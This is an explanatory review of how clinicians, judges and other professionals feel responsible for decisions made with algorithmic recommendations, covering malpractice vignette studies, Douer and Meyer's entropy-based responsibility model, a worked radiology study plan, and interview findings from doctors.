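# How responsible clinicians, judges and other professionals feel for decisions made with algorithmic recommendations

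## What felt responsibility means when an algorithm advises a professional

Many professionals now make decisions with advice from an algorithm. A radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked as abnormal. A judge sets bail after seeing a defendant's risk score, and a loan officer decides whether to lend after seeing an estimate of whether the applicant will repay. In each case, the professional still makes the final decision. Felt responsibility is the extent to which professionals report that they are answerable for that decision and its outcome.

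Interest in felt responsibility comes partly from social psychology, where "diffusion of responsibility" means that people feel less obliged to act when others could act too. Bleher and Braun (2022), in *Diffused responsibility*, apply the term to hospitals, where software developers, vendors and managers might now have to answer for a treatment along with the doctor. Whether the doctor therefore feels less responsible is an empirical question, and answering it requires care with the word "responsible", which covers at least five different things in ordinary speech.

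### One head scan

The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a hypothetical case used in a malpractice experiment. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with acute neurological symptoms and needs a CT scan of the brain to check for bleeding. An AI system correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleed and reports the scan as clear. The patient then receives t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that is dangerous when the brain is bleeding, and suffers irreversible brain damage.

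Asking this radiologist how far she is answerable for the missed bleed measures her felt responsibility. Her answer can depend on when she is asked. *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* (Smith, Birchley and Ives, 2023) distinguishes prospective responsibility, the duty to look after a patient, from retrospective responsibility, the judgment of past conduct against a standard. A radiologist could feel the duty fully while reading the scan and still think, a month later, that the miss was not her fault.

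Decision ownership is the sense that a decision expresses one's own judgment. Here it is probably high, since she looked at the images and disagreed with the software. Suppose instead that she had seen no bleed but reported one anyway, because the software had flagged it and she did not want to overrule it. The report would hardly express her judgment, but she might still feel that she had to answer for it because her name was on it.

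Accountability is a demand from other people that a professional explain and justify a decision. If the hospital holds a review and asks why she dismissed the flag, she is accountable, whatever she feels. Having less control does not automatically make a professional less accountable. Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said they remain accountable even when they do not fully control how the AI works.

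Liability is legal exposure to a claim or sanction for harm. Under the test that American and German law broadly share, a doctor is liable for malpractice if they owed the patient a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused the injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). If the patient had not been harmed, the hospital could still have called the radiologist to account, but a malpractice claim would have failed. Even when a clinician is liable, the employer usually pays the claim, as Smith and colleagues point out, though a lawsuit can still hurt the clinician's career and private life.

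Blame is the fault that other people assign after a bad outcome, and it can change even when the error is the same. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports how 282 mock jurors judged the radiologist who missed the bleed on the head scan. Nearly 75 percent found that she had failed in her duty of care when she had looked at the images only once, after the AI flagged them, compared with 53 percent when she had read them both before and after seeing the AI result. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an earlier experiment by the same group, which compared the case with versions in which the AI also missed the bleed or no AI was used. Mock jurors sided with the patient nearly three-quarters of the time when the AI had found the bleed, about 56 percent of the time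 when there was no AI, and half of the time when the AI had also missed it.

These are lay people's answers to a legal question, so they measure blame, which has some bearing on liability. They don't show how responsible radiologists feel, because the researchers didn't ask any. Professionals themselves distinguish between these notions. One doctor in *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British interview study, accepted being the one who signs the treatment orders, but asked about wrong advice, "how much of that blame falls on the developers?"

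### Causal contribution and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for an outcome only if she helped cause it, with some control over what happened, and knew enough about what her act might lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) adds freedom to act as a third condition; other accounts treat freedom as part of control. Advice from an algorithm can strengthen or weaken both the person's causal role and her knowledge.

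Advice can weaken the professional's causal share in an outcome by adding other contributors, a difficulty that philosophers call the problem of many hands. The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, three of whom died. Software errors, poor testing, bad interface design and weak follow-up of accident reports all played a part, and the investigators found it hard to blame any single person. In the radiologist's case, the other contributors include the people who trained the software, those who bought it and those who decided when the flag should appear.

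But advice can also make the professional's contribution stand out. In the head-scan case, the correct finding was already on the screen and the radiologist set it aside, so it is easy to see that her decision made the difference. A professional who follows the advice also contributes, since she could have stopped the result, but her contribution tends to be hidden because the result looks like what the software would have produced alone.

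Good algorithmic advice adds to what a professional knows. In the reader study *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, radiologists labelled head scans without an AI model and later with it, and their average accuracy rose by about 6 points to just under 94 percent. A flag from an AI model also makes it harder to plead ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) uses the example of John, who presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch, starts a treadmill and breaks Mary's arm. His ignorance looks like an excuse until we learn that he had not read the caution sign above the button. Most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance like this excuses a person only partly or not at all. An AI flag is like the caution sign, except that the flag is sometimes wrong.

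That difference worries Smith and colleagues. A hospital uses the system because it can find things that clinicians cannot, but also asks clinicians to catch the system's mistakes. If the system is opaque, they cannot tell a brilliant output from a faulty one, yet they are at fault if they follow a wrong recommendation or reject a right one. Frequent false alarms also erode knowledge. For example, a Therac-25 operator had grown so used to cryptic error messages that she ignored them, and so failed to notice an overdose.

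Doctors prescribe drugs whose biochemistry they could not explain. Bleher and Braun discuss the philosopher Alex London's argument that evidence of a model's accuracy should take precedence over an explanation of how it works. The argument seems right but incomplete. Knowing how often the software errs helps a radiologist judge a flag, but she still has to decide whether that particular flag is an error. Mock jurors do respond to error rates. Brown University reports that, in the version where the AI and the radiologist both missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from a half to a third when they learned how often the AI wrongly passes a scan as clear.

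### Four arrangements

How much discretion a professional has depends on what the institution does with the algorithm's output. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) presents a scale by the economist Alex Albright with four arrangements, from no algorithm to a rule that decides the case. In the two middle arrangements, the algorithm provides either a prediction, which is an estimate with no action attached, or a recommendation, which proposes an action, usually by applying a cut-off to the prediction.

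| Arrangement | Bail score | Call-screening score | Credit score | Imaging alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm | Judge goes by the file | Worker weighs the call and the family's history | Officer judges the application | Radiologist reads the scan unaided |
| Prediction only | Judge sees "low", "moderate" or "high" risk | Worker sees an estimate of risk to the child | Officer sees the estimated chance of default | Radiologist sees the probability of a bleed |
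| Prediction with recommendation | Judge also sees advice to release without money bail | Agency advises investigating above a cut-off | Lender advises refusal below a cut-off | Software flags the scan as abnormal |
| Rule that decides | The score alone settles release | Every call above the cut-off goes to investigation | Software refuses the loan | AI reports the scan and no radiologist reads it |

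The same score can belong in any row. Kentucky's 2011 bail score was a prediction. It added up points from twelve questions and gave judges only the resulting category. In June 2011 the legislature recommended no money bail for defendants with low or moderate scores, which moved the score down a row. Judges' decisions shifted, although the predictions had not changed.

The distinction between predictions and recommendations also applies to the other tools. A call-screening score, which estimates the risk to a child named in a report to a child welfare agency, is a prediction as long as the worker sees only a number. It carries a recommendation once the agency sets a level above which the worker should send someone out. Credit scores often come with a recommendation too, since the lender may advise refusal below a threshold and leave the final decision to an employee. An imaging alert also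 counts as a recommendation, even though it contains no instruction, because a cut-off has already turned a probability into a flag. A radiologist who reports "clear" on a flagged scan has gone against that recommendation.

The distinction between a prediction and a recommendation matters for responsibility because the legislature, agency or lender that chose the cut-off for a recommendation might share the blame. Strictly speaking, nobody can override a bare prediction either, because it doesn't propose a decision. Smith and colleagues doubt that the distinction matters much, and their argument is fair as a point about knowledge. They argue that if an opaque system produces probabilities that are supposed to be more accurate than a clinician's own, those probabilities will influence her in the same way as a recommendation would.

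### Follow or override, good or bad outcome

A professional can follow a recommendation, by deciding as it proposes, or override it, by deciding against it. Either decision can have a good or bad outcome, so there are four possible cases.

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Follow | The software flags a bleed, the radiologist reports one, and the patient has one | The software finds nothing, the radiologist agrees, and both have missed a bleed |
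| Override | The software flags a bleed, the radiologist reports a clear scan, and the scan is clear | The software flags a bleed, the radiologist reports a clear scan, and the patient is bleeding |

The malpractice experiments cover only decisions that end in harm. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which a physician accepts or rejects an AI recommendation and the patient is harmed. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the design with American and German adults and with German physicians. They kept the harm constant because a malpractice claim requires an injury. The head-scan experiments also keep the harm constant.

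There is very little evidence for the left-hand column. The closest study is *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), an experiment in which onlookers divided responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser, with higher scores assigning more to the adviser. When the decision-maker followed advice to behave well, human advisers scored 37.5 and AI advisers 35.0. When the advice was to behave selfishly, they scored 37.8 and 35.7. Onlookers therefore assigned slightly less responsibility to AI advisers than to human ones in both cases, but the differences are tiny, and good conduct is not the same as a good outcome. The ratings also come from onlookers, so they don't show how a professional feels after a successful override.

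In real bail and lending decisions, as McKay explains, mistakes become visible only after a lenient decision. A judge may learn that a defendant failed to appear after being released, but never finds out whether a defendant kept in jail would have appeared. Professionals asked to recall their bad outcomes will therefore recall mostly those that followed lenient decisions, whether or not they had taken the algorithm's advice.

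The grid also doesn't capture everything that affects blame. In the Penn State experiment, both versions of the radiologist belong in the same cell because both overrode the algorithm and had a bad outcome, yet the verdicts differed by more than 20 points.

### Why ask professionals at all

Some evidence suggests that felt responsibility is associated with more careful checking. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation created opportunities for error. Pilots who reported feeling accountable for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same pattern for students and commercial pilots. However, when Mosier and colleagues tried to impose accountability from outside, performance did not change significantly.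 The link with felt accountability emerged only in an analysis after the fact, and careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable.

The effect on overriding is harder to determine, because researchers often change people's formal responsibility without asking how responsible they feel. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) had 96 physicians diagnose ten written cases with AI advice. Physicians whose screen brought up responsibility when they and the AI disagreed got 72 percent of diagnoses right, against 59 percent in the control group. They were also less inclined to credit the diagnoses to themselves, which hints that performance can improve while the sense of ownership falls. Liu and Wu acknowledge that they did not measure whether these physicians felt more or less responsible.

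Professionals' willingness to use a system may depend on how much responsibility they expect to bear. The 22 professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan* were reluctant to rely on AI tools when legal responsibility was unclear. Smith and colleagues argue that a clinician who must take full responsibility for an opaque system's errors would be justified in refusing to use it.

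Self-reports are limited evidence, even of how a decision was made. For *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, Dreher, Sauer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 trainee general practitioners in Germany, and 14 said that the decision remains with the physician. Three of the 17 admitted that an AI answer had strongly influenced them, or nearly had. Any who were influenced without noticing could not have reported it.

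No questionnaire can establish who is in fact responsible. Smith and colleagues describe the clinician as a "moral crumple zone", who takes the blame and so protects the company that built the software. A radiologist who has accepted that role may sincerely say that she is entirely responsible for a missed bleed. Her answer is good evidence of how she feels and perhaps of how she will read the next scan. Whether the developer shares the responsibility depends on what it did and could have foreseen.

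## How to measure a professional's felt responsibility

Researchers usually measure felt responsibility by asking about it, and the answer depends on how they ask. They have to choose whose responsibility the question is about, whether the respondent knows the outcome, what kind of scale to use and how realistic the decision should be.

### Whose responsibility

The most direct way to measure felt responsibility is to ask respondents about their own conduct. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), members of the public supervised a simulated delivery drone and then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. The questionnaire has separate items for several things that people easily confuse with responsibility, and needs only small changes to suit a radiologist who missed a bleed.

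| What the item measures | Wording in the drone study | Adapted to the missed bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility | "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" | I was responsible for the missed bleed |
| Causal contribution | "I could have prevented the drone from crashing" | I could have caught the bleed |
| Knowledge | "I could have foreseen the crash of the drone" | I could have foreseen that my report might be wrong |
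| Self-blame | "To what extent do you think you are to blame for the drone crash?" | To what extent are you to blame for the missed bleed? |
| Deserved punishment | "To what extent should you be punished for the crash of the drone?" | To what extent should the hospital discipline you? |

Professionals find it easier to answer candidly about a colleague, or about "the doctor", because they don't have to confess anything. In *Exploring doctors' perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer*, most of the doctors interviewed said that responsibility for care stays with doctors and their team, but there was also a concern that future doctors might feel less responsible for decisions made with AI. The answer alone doesn't show whether this concern was an indirect report of their own experience or just a low opinion of the next generation.

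Professionals' ratings of their own and other people's responsibility can also differ because the questions are worded differently. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), students sorted factory items with a computer's help and rated another person's responsibility between 1 and 1.8 points higher than their own on a 7-point scale. After rescaling both sets of scores, Douer and Meyer concluded that people judge themselves and others alike. However, the items about the students themselves concerned how much they had contributed, while the item about another person was "a human remains responsible for the classification process". The gap could come from the change of person or the change of wording. A fair comparison needs the same wording for both people, and ideally the same events. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility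 in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) has a useful design for comparing ratings of the same events, in which participants work in pairs and the researchers compare the ratings of users and observers.

To measure felt responsibility, researchers should ask professionals how responsible they themselves feel. It also helps to ask about their colleagues when researchers suspect that respondents are giving the socially approved answer.

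### Before or after the outcome

In the drone study, the last flight ended in a crash whatever the participant chose, so everyone rated their responsibility after a bad outcome. This makes the ratings comparable, but it mixes participants' feelings about the decision with their reactions to the harm. The ratings also don't show how responsible people feel when a decision turns out well (the left-hand column of the grid in the previous section).

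Researchers can instead ask professionals how responsible they feel before anyone knows the outcome. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes a suitable procedure. Physicians answered a medical question unaided, saw an AI system's answer with its sources, and then kept or revised their own answer. They never learned whether the AI was right. Asking physicians after each final answer how responsible they feel would measure the feeling while it might still affect how carefully they check. The drawback is that when nothing has gone wrong, they may take "responsible" to mean little more than "this is my job".

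A study can ask professionals how responsible they feel both before and after they learn the outcome, but a physician who has just said she is fully responsible may feel bound to repeat that answer after a bad outcome. To check for this, researchers can ask a randomly chosen half of the sample only after the outcome and compare their answers with the later answers of those asked twice.

### Separate ratings or shared points

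When several parties are involved, a researcher can ask respondents to rate each one's responsibility separately. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* asked "To what extent is each actor responsible for the accident?" and collected ratings from 0 to 100 for the driver, the car and the manufacturer. The protocol *From Assistance to Autonomy* plans six responsibility items after each of four surgical scenarios, and the parties include the surgeon and the hospital. Separate ratings allow a respondent to hold everyone fully responsible, which is a coherent view of an accident with many causes.

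Responsibility can be measured by asking people to divide a fixed number of points between two parties, so that giving more to one leaves less for the other. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* used this method to have onlookers divide responsibility between a decision-maker and an adviser. The small difference between the shares given to human and AI advisers disappeared when the decision-maker had gone against advice to behave well. This kind of score shows how responsibility is divided but not how much there is in total. If a serious injury made both the radiologist and the software developer seem more responsible, their shares could stay the same.

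Drone supervisors left with only one option rated themselves as less responsible but did not rate the developer as more responsible. Shared points could not have shown this pattern, because points taken from one party must go to another. Shared points are better when the question is about division, such as how a hospital and a vendor should split the cost of a claim. They also prevent respondents from giving everybody the maximum. Separate ratings are better for measuring felt responsibility because they lose less information.

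### Vignette, simulation or real decision

A vignette experiment gives the researcher the most control. In the malpractice vignette used by Tacconelli and colleagues, the hospital's usual AI system recommends a standard or nonstandard dose of chemotherapy for a patient with ovarian cancer. Because the researchers wrote the doctor's decision into the vignette, they could randomly assign whether the doctor followed or overrode the recommendation. But respondents read about someone else's decision, and even if the text says "you", they can only report how they imagine they would feel.

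In a simulation, the professional makes the decision herself, so her rating of responsibility is about something she did, although no patient is at risk. The drawback is that she also chooses whether to follow the advice. A radiologist who overrides a flag is probably surer of her reading than one who defers to it, so a difference in their ratings may come from confidence rather than from overriding.

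Only real decisions involve a real patient, a reputation and the possibility of a lawsuit. They are also harder to study, because cases and outcomes differ, memories fade, and a doctor may hesitate to write down that she felt little responsibility for a patient's injury. Researchers could sensibly start with vignettes to find out which details matter, then use a simulation to see whether those details matter when professionals decide for themselves, and finally ask short questions after real decisions to check whether the pattern holds at work.

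### Comparing the feeling with the person's actual influence

None of these formats shows whether professionals feel responsible in proportion to their influence on the result. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to measure that influence. It covers causal responsibility, which is a person's actual contribution to an outcome, rather than role responsibility, which is the duties that come with the job.

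The model uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. Douer and Meyer define human responsibility as:

**Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)**

Z is the action taken, and Y is everything the automation contributed, including the data it collected and the action it proposed. H(Z) is the entropy of the action, and H(Z | Y) is the entropy that remains once Y is known. The ratio H(Z | Y) / H(Z) is therefore the share of the uncertainty about the action that the automation does not account for. Douer and Meyer attribute that share to the human.

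When software only advises and a person has the last word, the action is simply the person's choice, X, and the formula becomes:

**Resp = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)**

H(X, Y) is the joint entropy of the choice and the advice. The 2018 paper is the one to use for the formula, because the 2019 paper mistakenly subtracts H(X).

Suppose that software flags 50 of 100 head scans and a radiologist reports on all of them as follows.

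| | Reports a bleed | Reports a clear scan |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 45 |

She reports a bleed in half the scans, so H(X) is 1 bit. The software flags half of them, so H(Y) is also 1 bit. The four cells have probabilities of 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45, which gives a joint entropy of 1.469 bits. Her responsibility is (1.469 − 1) / 1, or about 47 percent.

The value is as high as 47 percent, although she overrode the software in only 10 cases out of 100, because even a few overrides make her reports much harder to predict from the flags. With one override of each kind instead of five, the value would be 14 percent. It would be 0 if she always followed the software or always reported the opposite of what it found, since her reports would then be perfectly predictable. If she ignored the software and tossed a coin, it would be 100 percent. A high value is therefore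 no sign of good work, and 47 percent does not mean that she deserves 47 percent of the blame.

The calculation also requires many decisions made under stable conditions. Douer and Meyer assume that the person and the automation do not change over time, but a radiologist learns how the software behaves and gets tired in the afternoon. They suggest limiting the calculation to stable periods, and otherwise checking how much the result depends on the assumptions.

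### How people's ratings compared with the measured value

In Douer and Meyer's 2019 experiments, students had to decide whether rectangles of varying height stood for intact or defective factory items. The two kinds overlapped in height, so nobody could be right every time. In the first experiment, each of 60 students did either an easy or a hard version of the task. Each made 100 decisions with a system that classified 69 percent of the items correctly and 100 with one that classified 87 percent correctly. In the second, 30 students did the hard version with two accurate systems. One had a much lower threshold for calling an item defective, so it raised many false alarms.

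After using each system, the students rated three statements from 1 to 7. The first was "I used the indications from the classification system to select an action". The others were that they had relied on the system more than on their own abilities, and that they could have done about as well without it. Douer and Meyer reversed the ratings for the first two, so a high average meant that the student had contributed a lot.

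| Task and system | Value for an ideal user | Measured value | Students' own rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy task, less accurate system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy task, accurate system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Hard task, less accurate system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Hard task, accurate system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Hard task, accurate system (second experiment) | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Hard task, accurate system with many false alarms | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

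The ideal user combines their own observations with the system's advice in the best possible way. Students came close to that, except when they were bad at the task and the system was good. In those cases they kept far more influence over the decisions than they should have, and would have decided better by doing what the system indicated.

Ratings rose and fell with the measured values, with a correlation of 0.94, and Douer and Meyer conclude that the students judged their contribution "quite accurately". That conclusion is too generous because the correlation is between six pairs of group averages, which can match almost perfectly even when individual ratings are a poor guide to individual contributions. Their further analysis also weakens the conclusion. In the first experiment, only about a third of the experimental set-up's effect on ratings was explained by what the students had actually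 contributed. Opinions about the system's quality played the largest part, and the students seem to have reasoned that a good system must have done most of the work.

A more basic problem is that the three statements are about reliance and contribution, and a professional can feel fully answerable for a decision to which she contributed little. The item about another person comes closer to measuring felt responsibility. When students did the hard task with the accurate system, they rated their own contribution 2.5 on average, but their agreement that a human remains responsible averaged 4.3. The model is best used as a comparison for answers to a question about felt responsibility. If radiologists whose measured influence is 10 percent report feeling entirely responsible, that difference is worth studying.

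An inquiry usually has to judge a single event, for which entropy can't be calculated. In 2011 the Swiss bank UBS reported losses of more than $2 billion from one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry later found that the bank had not acted on a warning from its own risk system, and its chief executive resigned. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) ask whether people should always have to resign for ignoring a warning, given how many warnings are false. They propose two measures of responsibility for single events.

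The first concerns the information behind the decision. It compares what the person should have believed, given all the evidence, with what the system's information alone would imply and with what the person's own information alone would imply. The measure uses D, the Jensen–Shannon distance, which expresses how different two sets of probabilities are:

**Resp = D(all, system) / [D(all, system) + D(all, own)]**

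The result is 0 if the person's own information added nothing and 1 if the system's information added nothing. It describes an ideal reasoner, so it is a benchmark for the person's contribution and does not show how she actually reasoned.

The second measure scores the chosen action by dividing its e^U by e^U for the best available action, where U is the expected utility, meaning the average value of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. The best action scores 1, and an action one unit worse scores about 0.37. But the score depends on the unit chosen. Doubling all the utilities would change the 0.37 to 0.14, so the measure is more useful for ranking decisions than for declaring one of them unreasonable.

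### Common failures and their signs

**Ceiling answers.** Many professionals answer any question about responsibility with a rule, such as "the doctor is always responsible". *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a work on designing AI tools around physicians' care and legal position, has such an answer as its title. In a survey, this pattern appears when nearly everyone chooses the top of the scale in every condition. A researcher may then report that the software made no difference, even though the scale could not have detected one.

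Interviews suggest that professionals' general statements about who is responsible may not show how they feel. The German trainees interviewed by Dreher and colleagues agreed that responsibility could not pass to a language model, but they also described feeling relief when they used one. One said that responsibility might be shared if a manufacturer accepted legal responsibility for a recommendation, which suggests that the rule against passing on responsibility is partly about the law. It therefore helps to ask about a particular decision and to ask for a comparison, for example "Do you feel more or less answerable for this report than if you had read the scan alone?" Separate questions about relief and worry can pick up changes that a question about responsibility misses.

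Professionals' ratings of someone else's responsibility don't show how responsible they would feel themselves. For *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026), 136 American clinicians who prescribe drugs read four cases in which an AI prescribing system contributed to harm. They rated the responsibility of a physician, a patient, a health system, a regulator and an AI company from 0 to 5. The paper treats these ratings as judgments of liability, and also as evidence that clinicians accept "more personal responsibility" when the system refers a case to them. But the clinicians were rating the physician in the case, and didn't say how they would feel in that position or whether they would accept a lawsuit. Readers can spot this mistake by checking whether the noun or the person changes between the questionnaire and the conclusion, as when "responsibility" becomes "liability"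 or the physician in the case becomes the clinician answering.

The label "responsibility" can mislead even when researchers use it carefully. *Check the box!*, a study of personnel selection, distinguishes accountability from responsibility, which it links to the duty of completing a task. A recruiter could feel a strong duty to finish the selection and still not feel answerable for a bad hire. Responsibility scores from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used comparable items.

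**Some studies recruit lay people in place of professionals.** The drone supervisors came from an online panel, Douer and Meyer's participants were mostly engineering students, and the surgical protocol recruits Romanian adults in general. Such samples are fine for testing a theory about people, or for learning what jurors might think. But these participants have no licence to lose and no years of training behind the judgment that the software contradicts, so their ratings may not match those of professionals. A paper's title may refer to clinicians even when the participants were lay people, but the recruitment paragraph shows who took part. The best remedy is to give the same material to lay people and professionals, as Tacconelli and colleagues did in Germany.

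Professionals who rarely override an algorithm do not necessarily feel less responsible for their decisions. A doctor may agree with the software because she would have made the same choice anyway, or follow it reluctantly and feel dreadful about it. The override rate is also a crude measure of the algorithm's influence. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) had critical care physicians choose from a grid of treatments, sorted their choices into those the AI mentioned, those next to them on the grid, and all others, and compared them with the choices of physicians who had no AI. If advice draws a physician towards a neighbouring treatment, a simple count of follows and overrides records an override and misses the influence.

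*Check the box!* suggests that people may accept automated advice uncritically because responsibility feels diffused when they share a task with a system. Researchers can test this explanation only if they measure the feeling separately from acceptance. If they infer the feeling from the acceptance rate, the explanation becomes true by definition.

### A worked study plan

A hospital might want to know whether radiologists feel less responsible for a report when software gives them a recommendation rather than only a prediction. Some ethicists doubt that this distinction matters much (see the previous section).

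Each radiologist reads 16 head scans in a simulation. For eight of them, the screen shows the estimated probability of a bleed. For the other eight, it shows only whether the software flags the scan as abnormal. The order is random. Each scan appears with the probability for half of the radiologists and with only the flag result for the rest, so that differences in scan difficulty can't be mistaken for an effect of the display. The software is wrong about two scans in each set of eight.

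Each case follows the sequence from the physician study described above. The radiologist records an unaided reading, sees the software's output, and then keeps or revises her report. This shows whether the software changed her mind. Recording her own reading first may make her feel more responsible than she would in normal work, but it should do so in both conditions.

**Items.** After each final report, she answers four questions on a scale from 0 to 100:

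1. How far are you answerable for this report?
2. How far does this report express your own judgment?
3. How much did the software contribute to this report?
4. If this report is wrong, how likely is a legal claim against you?

The first question measures felt responsibility, the main outcome. The others cover decision ownership, perceived contribution and expected liability, so the hospital can check whether the answers are correlated. After the last scan, the radiologist learns the true findings for four scans and answers the first question again for each.

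**Sample size.** The hospital must first decide what difference would matter. Assume it wants an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop of 5 points, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false positive. Assume also that a radiologist's ratings vary from scan to scan with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that the effect of the recommendation itself varies between radiologists with a standard deviation of 8 points. With k scans in each condition, the number of radiologists needed is approximately:

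**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (8² + 2 × 20² / k) / 5²**

With eight scans per condition, the middle bracket is 64 + 100 = 164, which gives about 52 radiologists. A correction for estimating the variation from the data raises this to 54. Recruiting 60 would allow for one in ten dropping out.

| Scans per condition | Radiologists needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 274 |
| 4 | 85 |
| 8 | 54 |
| 16 | 38 |

Having each radiologist rate more scans greatly reduces the number of radiologists needed at first, but each added scan helps less, because more scans don't reduce the differences between radiologists. Repeated cases also let the hospital compare each radiologist with herself. If it instead used two separate groups, with each person rating one scan, and radiologists' usual ratings also differed by a standard deviation of 20 points, it would need about 1,000 people. Liu and Wu's responsibility-allocation trial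 had 24 physicians in each group. With one rating per person, a comparison of two groups that size would probably detect only a difference of about 0.8 standard deviations or more.

The assumed standard deviations affect this calculation more than anything else, and copying them from a published paper can make the result badly wrong. Douer and Meyer report an "Sd" of about 0.2 for their students' ratings, which would mean almost everyone in a group gave the same answer. Their test statistics imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 on the 7-point scale, or 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so the reported figures are almost certainly standard errors. Even the corrected figure is a weak basis for predicting how radiologists will answer, because it comes from students sorting rectangles. A pilot with about ten radiologists would give a better, though rough, estimate and would also show whether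 they all answer 100.

The 864 ratings from 54 radiologists reading 16 scans each are not independent, because some people give high ratings to everything. The analysis should therefore use a mixed model, a regression that gives each radiologist and each scan its own average and lets the effect of the recommendation differ between radiologists. Sixteen decisions are too few to calculate each radiologist's value in Douer and Meyer's model. The students in their study made 50 practice decisions and 50 more with each system.

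The hospital will also want to compare how responsible radiologists feel for reports that followed the software and for reports that overrode it. The study can describe that difference but can't establish its cause, because the radiologists chose when to override. To test the cause, the hospital could add a short vignette at the end, with each radiologist randomly assigned one of two versions. Half would read that they had accepted the software's finding and half that they had rejected it, with the same error and the same injured patient in both versions.

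## Physicians: what they report when they follow or override decision support

Doctors interviewed about AI mostly say that responsibility for a decision stays with the doctor, but they are less sure that it will continue to feel that way. Researchers have rarely asked doctors how responsible they feel after a particular decision to follow or override advice, so the evidence is mostly general statements and observed choices.

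### German trainees on relief and responsibility

Dreher and colleagues interviewed their 17 general practice trainees by video between March and June 2026. All were qualified doctors in the state of Baden-Württemberg, and 15 of them used AI at least several times a week, mainly through free apps on their own devices. They used chatbots such as ChatGPT to suggest possible diagnoses, look up drug doses and check conclusions they had already reached.

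Eleven trainees said that responsibility remains with the doctor, who cannot delegate it to AI. Seven were concerned that AI support will make doctors feel less responsible or lead them to hand decisions over. Five trainees expressed both views, according to the participant numbers the paper gives for each theme. The views are compatible, because a trainee can believe that responsibility cannot pass to a language model and that doctors can still come to feel less responsible.

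The seven trainees' comments are weaker evidence that feelings of responsibility fade than they first seem. Dreher and colleagues describe the theme as a concern, although their name for it, "sense of shared responsibility", suggests something the trainees had experienced. In the quotation they chose to illustrate it, a trainee is guessing about doctors in general, saying "it could be" that a doctor feels less responsible.

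Trainees described relief at having the model's outside perspective, which they said could make a decision feel easier while leaving their professional responsibility unchanged. Several thought this difference between how a decision feels and who is responsible for it could mislead a doctor. But the relief can have more than one cause. Eleven trainees said that AI reduces their uncertainty, and nine used it to confirm an assessment they had already made. One explained that in a hospital you call the senior physician, whereas in a general practice you are on your own and more inclined to ask AI.

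A doctor can be relieved that a second opinion agrees with hers and still feel fully responsible for the decision. The interviews don't separate this relief from a feeling of being less responsible for any mistake.

The trainees said less about overriding. Four said they discard the AI's answer if it keeps contradicting what they know, and one of them dismissed such answers as "nonsense". None of them described rejecting the advice as a burden. Following the advice seems to be more of a problem when doctors don't know the answer themselves. Seven trainees thought that general practitioners are especially tempted to accept advice uncritically, because their field is broad and they often have no colleague to ask.

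Of the 48 trainees contacted, 17 took part, all of whom had chosen to use AI. The interviewer was also a general practice trainee, which may have made it easier for them to admit feeling relieved but harder to admit letting a chatbot decide.

### Interviews elsewhere in Europe

Doctors in earlier interviews gave much the same answer about who is responsible. For *Exploring doctors' perspectives on precision medicine and AI in colorectal cancer*, researchers interviewed ten physicians in six European countries between May 2023 and January 2024. The interviews lasted 26 minutes on average, and the answers mostly concerned hypothetical future tools.

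One Dutch physician in that study argued that responsibility should stay with doctors because they decide whether an AI tool is good enough to use, so if they rely on it, they are also responsible for checking that it works. On this view, doctors must answer for the decision to follow advice. A French physician predicted that doctors would find it "very difficult to feel as responsible as they are today" with a bot involved. Both could be right, since doctors could have this duty without feeling as responsible as they do now.

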